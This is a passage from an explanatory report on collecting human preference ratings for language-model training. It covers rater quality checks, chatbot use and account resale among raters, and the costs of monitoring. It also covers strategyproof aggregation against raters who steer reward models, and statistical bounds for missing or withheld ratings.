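The usual alternative is to have an expert rate some of the same items, then check how often the rater agrees with the expert. This works badly for preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer output A on a typical item, and the expert is also 70% likely to choose it. A careful rater agrees with the expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time and a random clicker agrees 50% of the time, so a disagreement is very weak evidence of carelessness.

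A self-consistency check shows the rater the same item twice and compares the two answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes both checks with a model in which the rater reads a share η of items carefully and clicks at random on the rest:

- Chance of agreeing with the expert: ½ + c̄η/2
- Chance of agreeing with oneself: ½ + (1 − δ)η/2

Here c̄ is high when items are clear-cut and the expert leans the same way as other people. It is 0.16 in the example above. A careful rater contradicts their own earlier answer with probability δ/2. A self-consistency check gives more information per checked item than an expert check when 1 − δ is greater than c̄. This tends to be the case on close calls, but an expert check can be more informative when the answers are obvious. A golden question is in effect an expert check on items where c̄ is close to 1.

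The next table compares a careful rater with one who clicks at random on a fifth of items. It assumes that careful raters get 98% of golden questions right and give a repeated item the same rating 90% of the time. The last column shows how many checked items the collector needs to tell the two raters apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Careful rater passes | Partly careless rater passes | Items needed |
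|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 98% | 88% | About 60 |
| Same item twice | 90% | 82% | About 200 |
| Expert, on close calls | 58% | 56% | About 10,300 |

A better expert test would also use the true split of opinion on each item, which no real collector knows. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that even with this information, the expert would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater on three of four preference datasets. The fourth needed far fewer because its preferences were mostly clear. If someone rates 1,000 items in a week and the expert has to recheck several hundred of them, the collector might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

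Repeated items cost money too, and some raters will remember their earlier answers. On sensitive subjects, repeats also make honest raters who find the choice difficult look worse than raters who always give the cautious answer, because the honest raters will sometimes contradict themselves. Repeats are useless on items masked with randomised response, since the rater should send the same masked answer both times.

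### Ratings without a settled opinion

Even careful raters can contradict themselves when they have no firm view. Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types and suggest a different response to each. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In each example, one person scores the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

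| Type of rating | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
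| Measurement artefact: the task or a misreading produced the score | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points, and in 44 of the 136, the items were identical. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures cover only people who had changed their scores substantially, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also had to infer what the raters thought,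 relying heavily on the content of each item.

PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores discussed earlier, was used to test the effect of wording. When the same rater scored two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of the same request.

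Nobody knows whether removing inconsistent raters makes the labels more accurate. In PluriHarms, removing them flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. Someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who tries to distinguish between prompts can more easily give inconsistent scores. If "harmful" is the safe answer for a worried rater, filtering for consistency would keep people who always give it and remove some who are trying to be honest. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

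They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so collectors can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting. Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning every time.

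### Fatigue and distress

A rater's judgement may also change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label violent or abusive material may carry the strain into later rating work, or that the items they are rating may themselves be distressing. They predict that strained raters will favour replies offering immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain has changed preference ratings.

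Checks on agreement between raters could miss such a change if everyone works under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead propose looking for drift in the ratings, using records that collectors often have already:

- the time a rater has spent working and the gaps between answers
- the share of distressing prompts among the rater's recent items
- the dates of changes to instructions, models or company policy

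Drift that remains after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions would support the hypothesis. A collector could also show the same items early and late in a session. If both copies appear within a few minutes, the rater is probably in the same state for both, so comparing the ratings would not measure fatigue.

Fear, like fatigue, might make ratings drift. If ratings of political answers become more cautious just after a vendor suspends a group of workers, the suspensions may be the cause. The remedy for drift is shorter sessions, breaks or fewer distressing items. Penalising tired raters would only add to their worries.

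### Chatbots and borrowed accounts

The best argument for closer monitoring is that raters may be having a chatbot do the rating for them. A chatbot can probably pass golden questions that a reward model picked for their obvious answers, and it can be more consistent than a person.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys with written answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones with 250 people in July and August 2025. They logged keystrokes and flagged people for AI use if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. They could not confirm who had actually used AI.

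Other estimates vary just as widely:

- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This is at best an upper limit, since people copy and paste for innocent reasons.
- Stanford GSB, Stanford's business school, describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users who were promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. Nearly a third said they had used it in some of their survey work.
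- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from another. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool.

The choice of platform seems to matter a great deal, so a collector may gain more by changing where it recruits than by watching raters more closely. Asking raters not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 people on Prolific who were asked not to use it, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked, though that difference could be chance.

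Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%. Also, 29.4% of people gave irrelevant or one-word answers, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the logging.

Preference ratings are harder to monitor than written answers because raters don't paste anything. A rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot which output is better, and click on its choice, leaving a keystroke log that looks normal. Browser agents can also do the clicking. These agents were not generally available when Xu and Malkin ran their surveys. In the researchers' tests, some agents identified themselves as AI when asked, so a direct question may catch a few.

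A rater can also hand the work to another person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Pay varies by country, so people in lower-paid countries buy or borrow European and North American accounts and hide their location by routing their connection through a home in the account's country. When a reporter advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

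Some sellers are fraudsters. A reporter paid $100 for an account, was asked for $50 more and never received the account. The investigation therefore shows that the market exists, but not how many ratings come from it. The people working through bought accounts may be skilled and careful, and their ratings would then pass every quality check. But the collector would have the wrong age, country and background for them, and they would have a strong reason to avoid any answer that might draw attention.

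Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also looks for suspicious behaviour in real time. An account owner can pass a single check at sign-up and then give the password to someone else, so platforms have a reason to repeat face scans, one of the practices at issue in the noyb complaints.

### What monitoring costs

A collector that monitors raters closely has to store what it records, and a breach of those records can harm raters even if the collector never misuses them. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security breach that may have exposed user data. Hausfeld, a law firm suing over the breach, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from a platform holding face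 scans, tax details and screenshots of workers' computers. The Jerusalem Post reports at least seven lawsuits and says that Mercor denies wrongdoing.

The table ranks checks from least to most intrusive. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends several of the less intrusive ones, including checks on response times, duplicate answers and the consistency of personal details.

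| Check | What the collector records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | Ratings grouped under a code | Chatbots, and lies about contested items |
| Repeated items | Ratings grouped under a code | Consistent lies and misunderstandings |
| Response times and duplicate answers | The time and content of each answer | People who wait before clicking |
| Cross-checked personal questions | Details such as age and years at an address | False details that fit together |
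| Copy and paste events | Some actions on the rating page | Photographs of the screen |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | Most of what happens on the rating page | A chatbot on another device |
| Screenshots of the rater's computer | Whatever is on the screen, including private messages | A chatbot on another device |
| Identity documents and face scans | Legal name and face | Owners who pass the check and hand over the work |

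The order is a judgement, and how a collector carries out a check also matters. An intermediary can verify identities without giving the collector names, as in the one-time code arrangement, but a keystroke log may reveal the ratings.

Response times are also less useful than they seem, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

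The fear a check adds can outweigh its benefit. If keystroke logging raises the feared chance of a $20 loss in the earlier example from 2% to 3%, the expected cost of an honest answer rises by 20 cents per item, while a false answer costs no more than before and is no easier to detect. A collector should therefore start with the milder checks and add others only if it finds a problem the milder ones can't handle.

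### How filtering removes honest minorities

Collectors sometimes drop raters who often disagree with the majority. Suppose 100 people rate 30 items with obvious answers and 10 contested ones. On the contested items, 80 people always prefer A and 20 always prefer B.

| Rater | Agreement with the majority, all 40 items | Accuracy on obvious items |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, careful | 100% | 100% |
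| Prefers A, clicks at random half the time | 75% | 75% |
| Prefers B, careful and honest | 75% | 100% |
| Prefers B, careful, but reports A | 100% | 100% |

A rule that removes anyone who agrees with the majority less than 80% of the time will remove honest dissenters as well as careless raters. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer A and 20 prefer B. If those 20 answer honestly, the rule removes them all, and recorded support for A rises from 80% to 100%. Raters who learn about the rule have a new reason to hide their views.

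Golden questions avoid this mistake, because the honest dissenter gets all the obvious items right. But the rater in the last row also passes, and no other check in the intrusiveness table reliably detects that rater.

The collector can test whether a filter is removing dissenters. If most of the raters it keeps prefer A on contested items and most of those it removes prefer B, the filter is probably removing a point of view, because random clicking can move a group's answers toward an even split but not past it. The collector should then keep the removed group's ratings, or train one reward model with them and one without, and compare the two on contested subjects.

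### What should happen after a failed check

Even a good check will fail some careful raters. With the 5% error rate used above, 50 of every 1,000 careful raters would fail each time. AI detectors have the same problem. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of authentic ones, and is right 98.7% of the time when it flags something. The second figure depends on how common AI answers are. If 100 of 10,000 answers came from AI and the tool caught 90 of them, it would also flag about 59 human answers, so about 40% of the flagged answers would be written by people. Someone who writes 100 explanations without AI would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

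Penalties often rest on weaker evidence than this. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers said they had seen AI-generated ones. Of those 44, nearly two-thirds had relied on writing that looked AI-generated in style, and only five had used a detection tool. Seventeen had rejected work, and 17 had blocked workers.

The following rules would limit the harm to honest raters:

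- **Before the work starts:** Tell raters which kinds of checks to expect, what the collector records, when it deletes the records and how the results affect pay. It need not reveal which items are golden questions.
- **Evidence:** Never penalise a rater for a single answer, for disagreeing with other raters or for anything they report on a contested or masked item.
- **Pay:** Pay the base rate for completed work after a first failed check, and put only the bonus at risk. Excluding ratings from training shouldn't automatically cost the rater money. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI.
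- **Explanation:** Show the rater the failed items, their answers and the reasons for the expected ones. The collector then has to retire those golden questions, because raters may share them.
- **Appeal:** Let someone outside the vendor decide within a few days, seeing the answers but not the rater's name. Anonymous raters can appeal with their entry code. If the appeal succeeds, restore the bonus and any lost access to work, and pay for the time lost.
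- **Faulty questions:** If many otherwise accurate raters fail the same golden question, remove it and correct everyone's pay.
- **Suspension:** Stop offering work only after repeated failures on different days and a chance to appeal.

Paying raters who fail a check may attract cheats. If 10% of 1,000 raters cheat once for a base rate of £1, the collector loses £100, or 10p per rater, which is a small sum for reassuring the rest. If 84% cheat, the share Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, paying everyone would be hard to justify, and the collector would do better to recruit elsewhere. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial of how pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties affect AI use in surveys. It is due to end on 31 December 2026 and should give collectors better evidence on whether penalties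 are worth the distrust they cause.

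## Combining ratings when raters try to steer the model

Some raters read every item carefully and then falsify their ratings to change what the model learns. They may expect the collector to build something they oppose, such as a system that will replace them at work. Others may have nothing against the collector but exaggerate because they expect other raters to do the same. Making honesty safe would stop frightened raters from falsifying their ratings, but it would not stop raters who want to steer the model.

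Privacy protection doesn't remove raters' motive to steer the model, and it may make steering safer for them, since a developer can't bar raters it can't identify. Golden questions won't catch these raters either, so the collector's remaining option is to combine ratings in a way that gives raters nothing to gain from false ones.

### Why averages invite exaggeration

Suppose five raters would honestly score an output 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. The mean is 4.8. If the lowest rater reports 0 instead of 2, the mean falls to 4.4, which is closer to the 2 they want. The median, or middle score, stays at 4. That rater can move the median only by reporting a score above 4, which moves it further from 2. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so the median is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting,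 whatever the others report.

Using the mean also makes exaggeration spread. If the three lowest raters report 0 and the highest reports 10, the rater whose true score is 6 gets a mean of 3.2 by being honest and 4 by reporting 10. The collector ends up with three 0s and two 10s, and can't tell mild views from strong ones.

Comparisons between outputs have a similar weakness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, a standard reward model ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another output, averaged over all the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data and the same number of ratings for every pair.

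Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three outputs X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them Y, X, Z.

| What raters report | Count for X | Count for Y | Count for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | **80%** | 70% | 0% |
| The 40 falsely put Z above X | 60% | **70%** | 20% |

The 40 raters who like Y best claim that Z is better than X, which nobody believes. This puts Y first, even though 60% of raters still report that they prefer X to Y.

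*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* assumes that raters act strategically once they understand how their ratings are combined. A collector with a strategyproof rule could safely publish it instead of relying on secrecy.

### How one rater can ruin the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* models how much a rater likes an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features. In one of its examples (names added here), Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features. Answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail.

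| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1** | 0.75 |
| Total if Ana claims to dislike detail as much as she likes humour | 0.5 | **0.75** |

A method that maximises the total rating picks A if both raters are honest. If Ana lies, it picks B, which she prefers. A similar example shows that the same lie also works against a method that maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

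A lie can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each have a mild preference for accuracy, with a weight of 0.1. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy, so it is worth 0.99 to them in total. Answer B contains a trace of something an eleventh rater wants, which makes it worth 0.01 to that rater. B is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater falsely reports a weight of 1 for emoji, B's total rises to 1 and it beats A. The group gets an answer worth 0.01 instead of 0.99.

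The collector infers the eleventh rater's weight from how consistently they choose, so they don't have to state one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, if two answers differ in accuracy by one unit, a rater with a weight of 0.1 picks the more accurate one about 52% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time. Raters can therefore exaggerate just by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. The damage in this example is severe because one rater can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

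The same paper proves that any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents manipulation in every situation, may in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible total value to k raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if one voter always decides. Suppose Ana is that voter in a group of ten. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while her second choice is worth nearly 1 to everybody. The method must pick her favourite, for a total of about 1 instead of nearly 10.

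### A method based on the median

The median avoids this result in the five-score example because the raters disagree along a single scale. The paper's own method relies on a similar restriction. It assumes that training can adjust each feature independently, so that any amount of humour can go with any amount of detail. Raters then in effect vote on each feature separately. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

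1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Find the range of weights that is plausible for each rater, given the limited data.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
4. Score each candidate model by the worst of these medians for that model, and choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose five raters' weights for humour are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1, so using either would make the model funnier. If the first rater exaggerates and reports −10, the median stays at 1, but the mean falls to −1 and the model would learn to be less funny.

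If the collector knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. It has to estimate them, and an error can push a median across zero, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. The factor κ is larger if a rater's comparisons leave out some kinds of answers that the model could learn to give. Giving each rater four times as many comparisons halves the limit.

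The resulting model can fall short of the best one by up to

C₁ × √(d ln(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × κ* × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's answers. The left-hand term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more raters join. The right-hand term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, a collector with ten times as many raters needs 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same, or 1,000 times as many in total. These are upper limits, and the paper has no experiments to show how large the loss would be in practice.

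The left-hand term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the group grows, which doesn't happen if opinion is lopsided. If 60 raters have a weight of −1 for some feature and 40 have a weight of 5, the median is −1 but the mean is 1.4. More raters with the same mix of views won't close that gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A median would drop the grants however badly the minority needed to know about them, because it treats a rater who really does care more the same as one who exaggerates.

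The method would be hard to use with current reward models, which don't compute scores by adding up a short list of known features. It also needs many comparisons from each rater, and the collector has to know which ones came from the same person. A one-time entry code would be enough to link them, but someone with several codes would count as several raters. *BA-DPO (2026)*, which also models raters individually, recommends treating the identifiers and the estimates of each person's bias as personal data.

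### Charging for influence

Another approach adds up participants' preferences in the usual way but charges participants for changing the outcome. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model and its training costs, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and its preferences. Without payments, a group that values every answer to some degree, but not equally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite.

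The remedy is to charge each group for the loss it causes the others. Suppose three hospitals are choosing between two models, with values in thousands of dollars.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Hospital 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Hospital 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | **15** | 13 |

Model A wins. Without Hospital 1, the others would have chosen B and received a total of 11 instead of 5, so Hospital 1 pays the difference of 6. It still gains 4, compared with 2 if it had let B win. Hospitals 2 and 3 pay nothing because the result would be the same without either of them. If Hospital 2 claims that B is worth 10 to it, B wins, but Hospital 2 then pays 6 for a model worth 7 to it, a gain of 1. If it had been honest, it would have gotten A, worth 3, for free.

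Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. Groups could exaggerate their size or their disagreement with the other group. Either lie got a group a model it liked better, but raised its charge by more than the benefit, so groups did best by reporting honestly in every case tested.

These payments suit firms, which use the model, can put a price on it and expect to pay for it, but raters expect to be paid. The collector could deduct the charge from a flat fee, but raters whose honest views changed the result would lose the most money. That would confirm the fears of raters who already worry about losing pay for an unusual opinion.

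Calculating the charges exactly takes an extra training run for each participant. That may be feasible for three hospitals but not for 1,000 raters, and most of their charges would be close to zero anyway. Sun and colleagues suggest either reusing model versions saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some charges negative.

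### When raters act together

A strategyproof method protects against manipulation by one rater acting alone, but raters can still trade votes. Suppose a rater gains their weight for a feature if the model has it and loses the same amount if it doesn't.

| Rater | Weight for jokes | Weight for emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 2 |
| Cal | −3 | −3 |

Both medians are −1, so the model learns to avoid jokes and emoji. If Ana pretends to like emoji and Ben pretends to like jokes, both medians become positive and the model learns to use both. Ana and Ben each go from −1 to 1, while Cal falls from 6 to −6.

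Privacy methods can help or hinder such a group, depending on who adds the noise. When raters mask their own answers with noise, anyone who overrides the mask gains extra influence. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved that this weakness affects every accurate method in which raters send masked answers without further exchanges. It can get worse as the number of possible answers grows.

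In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with a method that limits how far any one example can move the model and then adds noise. Groups that coordinated changes to their data had less influence on these classifiers than on ordinary ones. The method would also reduce the influence of a group of raters with a legitimate complaint.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) explains how differential privacy limits what a person can gain by lying. If a trained model satisfies central differential privacy at a small ε, that gain is at most about 2ε, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. At ε = 0.01, the limit is 2% for one person and about 20% for ten people acting together. But an honest answer has equally little effect, so this protection doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest. It may still be enough for people who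 dislike lying.

### Documented cases

There seem to be no published cases of raters coordinating to mislabel outputs in order to steer a language model. Their absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since raters would have reason to hide it and their ratings would look like honest ones.

The documented cases of collective action are mostly about working conditions. SOMO reports that workers in Dublin at Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition, better wages, and improved leave and redundancy terms. In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana, writing as an annotator on Apple projects in Spain, lists refusal, individual protest, lawsuits, collective action and unionisation as ways she and her colleagues resist. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, the subject of 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, also campaigns over conditions.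 Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect such workers across countries and support them in labour disputes. Any of these groups could make it easier for raters to coordinate, though none of the reports describes a plan to falsify data.

The closest case of workers resisting the purpose of the data comes from garment factories near Delhi, where the workers were producing video rather than ratings. Yadav (2026), in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*, reports that managers asked tailors to wear head cameras, saying that the footage would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The tailors didn't believe this explanation and began to suspect that the footage was for AI. Some of them opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found that the devices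 were recording their hands and conversations.

### Why open refusal is better than hidden falsification

Raters can also refuse together. *Data Leverage (2020)* calls this a data strike, in which people withhold or delete data to pressure a company. A strike can bias the results if only one side joins, but the collector can at least see it.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters prefer output A, and that 20 of the 40 who prefer B oppose the project. If those 20 openly refuse to answer, the collector knows that support for A in the whole group is between 60% and 80%, and it can ask them why they refused. If they report A instead, the collector sees 80% support and no sign that anything is wrong. If the objectors want to spoil the model rather than protect themselves, they might coordinate on the most damaging false answer.

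This is a good argument for giving raters a formal way to object, which has limited precedents. Scale AI told AFP, in a story carried by CTV News, that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers an anonymous support hotline. These measures protect people from upsetting material, but a rater who objects to the model's purpose needs something more. An objection button could let raters specify whether the problem is the content, the instructions or the intended use, with a separate option for running out of time. The collector would pay for objections at the normal rate and exclude them from quality scores. Otherwise, a paid rater would still be better off giving a false rating.

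Some raters would use a paid objection to avoid work, so the collector might need to limit how many each person can make before someone reviews them. Since an objection can reveal a rater's views, an independent intermediary should receive the objections and give the collector only totals.

A determined opponent may still prefer to give false ratings, because these change the model and an objection may change nothing. Objecting therefore has to have consequences. For example, the collector could promise to pause an item if 10% of raters object to it, and to publish the number of objections and its response to them. This would give organised groups a new way to block items, but they would have to do it openly. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a system reduces false ratings.

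## Measuring how much silence and falsification remain

To find out whether a protection makes raters more honest, a collector can run a pilot that gives it to a randomly chosen group of raters and compares their ratings with everyone else's. Comparing ratings from before and after the protection was added won't settle the question, because the raters, items and models will have changed too.

### Setting up the pilot

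Suppose the collector has a list of 2,000 raters. It randomly assigns half to its ordinary procedure and half to the same procedure with one added protection, such as the one-time codes. Both groups get the same items and the same pay. The collector has to assign the groups before it sends the invitations, and the second group's invitation has to mention the protection, because some fearful raters will decide at that point whether to take part.

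A batch might contain ten contested items and 30 with an obvious answer. Before the pilot starts, the collector should write down which items count as contested and which answer looks safer on each. Otherwise it could search the results for whichever items happened to differ. It then compares the two groups on five measures:

- the share of invited raters who finish the batch
- the share of items they skip, counted separately for contested and uncontested items
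- the share of safe answers on contested items
- the share of correct answers on uncontested items
- the time they spend on each item

The uncontested items serve as a control, because fear shouldn't change how anyone rates a recipe that leaves out the main ingredient. If protection changes those ratings, it has probably changed how carefully people read. Response time is better for comparing groups than for judging individuals, though tossing coins to mask an answer adds to it.

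If about 70% of people normally take part, a pilot as small as the postal trial with Gulf War veterans has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in participation rates only if that difference is nearly 18 percentage points or larger. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of six points is enough.

Raters may also talk to each other. If those in the ordinary group hear on a forum that others were offered anonymity, they may trust the collector less, which would make the protection look more effective than it is. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals to each group reduces this problem, but teammates' ratings tend to be correlated, so the pilot would need more people.

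### What missing ratings could hide

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 raters in the ordinary group answer a contested item, and 420 of them prefer output A. That is 60% of those who answered. The other 300 might all prefer B or all prefer A, so the share of the whole group that prefers A lies between 42% and 72%. In general,

share preferring A = r × a + (1 − r) × u

where r is the share who answer, a is the share of those people who prefer A, and u is the unknown share among everyone else. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the gap between the bounds is 1 − r, the share who didn't answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that a single estimate usually depends on an untestable assumption about the missing answers, while bounds don't.

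In the protected group, 900 people answer and 495 of them prefer A.

| | Ordinary procedure | Added protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, of those who answer | 60% | 55% |
| Possible share of the whole group | 42% to 72% | 49.5% to 59.5% |
| Possible Bradley-Terry score difference | −0.32 to 0.94 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Possible share, if 30% to 70% of the silent raters prefer A | 51% to 63% | 52.5% to 56.5% |

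The ratings from the ordinary procedure don't show which output most people prefer. The protected group's ratings are almost enough to show that most people prefer A, but by a smaller margin than the ordinary group's 60% suggested.

More ratings don't narrow these bounds if the same share of people stays silent. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes reporting the midpoint of the bounds, with a margin that covers both chance and missing answers. For the ordinary group, that would be 57%, give or take 15 points, and the margin would still be 15 points if ten times as many people were invited.

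Dominitz and Manski recalculate the margin of error for a US presidential poll from the summer of 2024, in which about 1.4% of the voters contacted took part. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% backed Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about everyone else, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of the others backed him reduces the margin to 19.7 points. A collector faces the same uncertainty about non-respondents if it relies on a thumbs-up button that only one customer in 100 uses.

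The pilot also suggests that raters who preferred B were more likely to stay silent. Because the groups were formed at random, about 700 of the protected raters would have answered under the ordinary procedure, and about 420 of those (60%) would have chosen A. If the protection's only effect was to bring in 200 more raters, then 495 − 420 = 75 of those 200 preferred A, or 37.5%, with a standard error of about ten points.

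That calculation fails if the protection also changed what people reported. If 20 of the original 700 switched from A to B, the number of newcomers who prefer A would be 95, not 75. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) uses a randomised change that affects whether people respond but not the opinion being measured. An extra reminder sent to a random half of the raters might meet that condition better than a privacy protection does.

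Bounds can sometimes reveal falsification too. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people in each group answer, with 680 choosing A under the ordinary procedure and 570 choosing it with protection. Allowing for any answers from the missing 50, the bounds are 68% to 73% and 57% to 62%. Both groups come from the same pool, so if everyone who answered had been honest, the ranges should overlap, apart from chance. The six-point gap is nearly three standard errors, so missing ratings and chance together are unlikely to explain it. Some people probably gave false or careless ratings in at least one group.

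### What weighting assumes

Weighting is the usual way to turn incomplete answers into a single estimate. The collector divides raters into groups and weights each group's result by its share of everyone invited. Suppose the ordinary group has 500 new raters and 500 experienced ones. Among the new raters, 300 answer and 150 of them prefer A. Among the experienced raters, 400 answer and 270 of them prefer A. Weighting the new and experienced raters equally gives (50% + 67.5%) / 2 = 58.75%, compared with 60% before weighting.

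The weighted estimate is right only if the new raters who refused have the same views as the new raters who answered, and likewise for experienced raters. *Survey Statistics* (2025) states more formally that, within each group, whether people respond must be independent of their answer. Fear breaks this condition when people stay silent because of the answer they would have given. If only 37.5% of the silent raters in each group prefer A, the true share is about 53%, and weighting has removed less than a fifth of the error.

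Adding more groups might help if the new traits predict both silence and opinion. But asking for more personal details makes raters easier to identify. Dominitz and Manski show that when nothing is known about the people who refused, knowing the traits of those who answered doesn't narrow the bounds. A collector should therefore report the bounds first, then the weighted estimate along with the assumption behind it.

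### "No preference" and "prefer not to say"

If the screen offers only A, B and "skip", the collector can't tell a rater who thinks the two outputs are equally good from one who has a view but won't share it. Only the first rater is telling the collector something about the outputs.

Suppose 450 of 1,000 raters choose A, 300 choose B, 150 choose "no preference" and 100 choose "prefer not to say". The collector can count each "no preference" as half a vote for each output, which gives A 525 votes. Only the preferences of the 100 who chose "prefer not to say" are unknown, so A's share lies between 52.5% and 62.5%. If the 250 raters who chose neither A nor B had skipped the item instead, the bounds would have been 45% and 70%.

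Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Without that option, some people give opinions they don't hold, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

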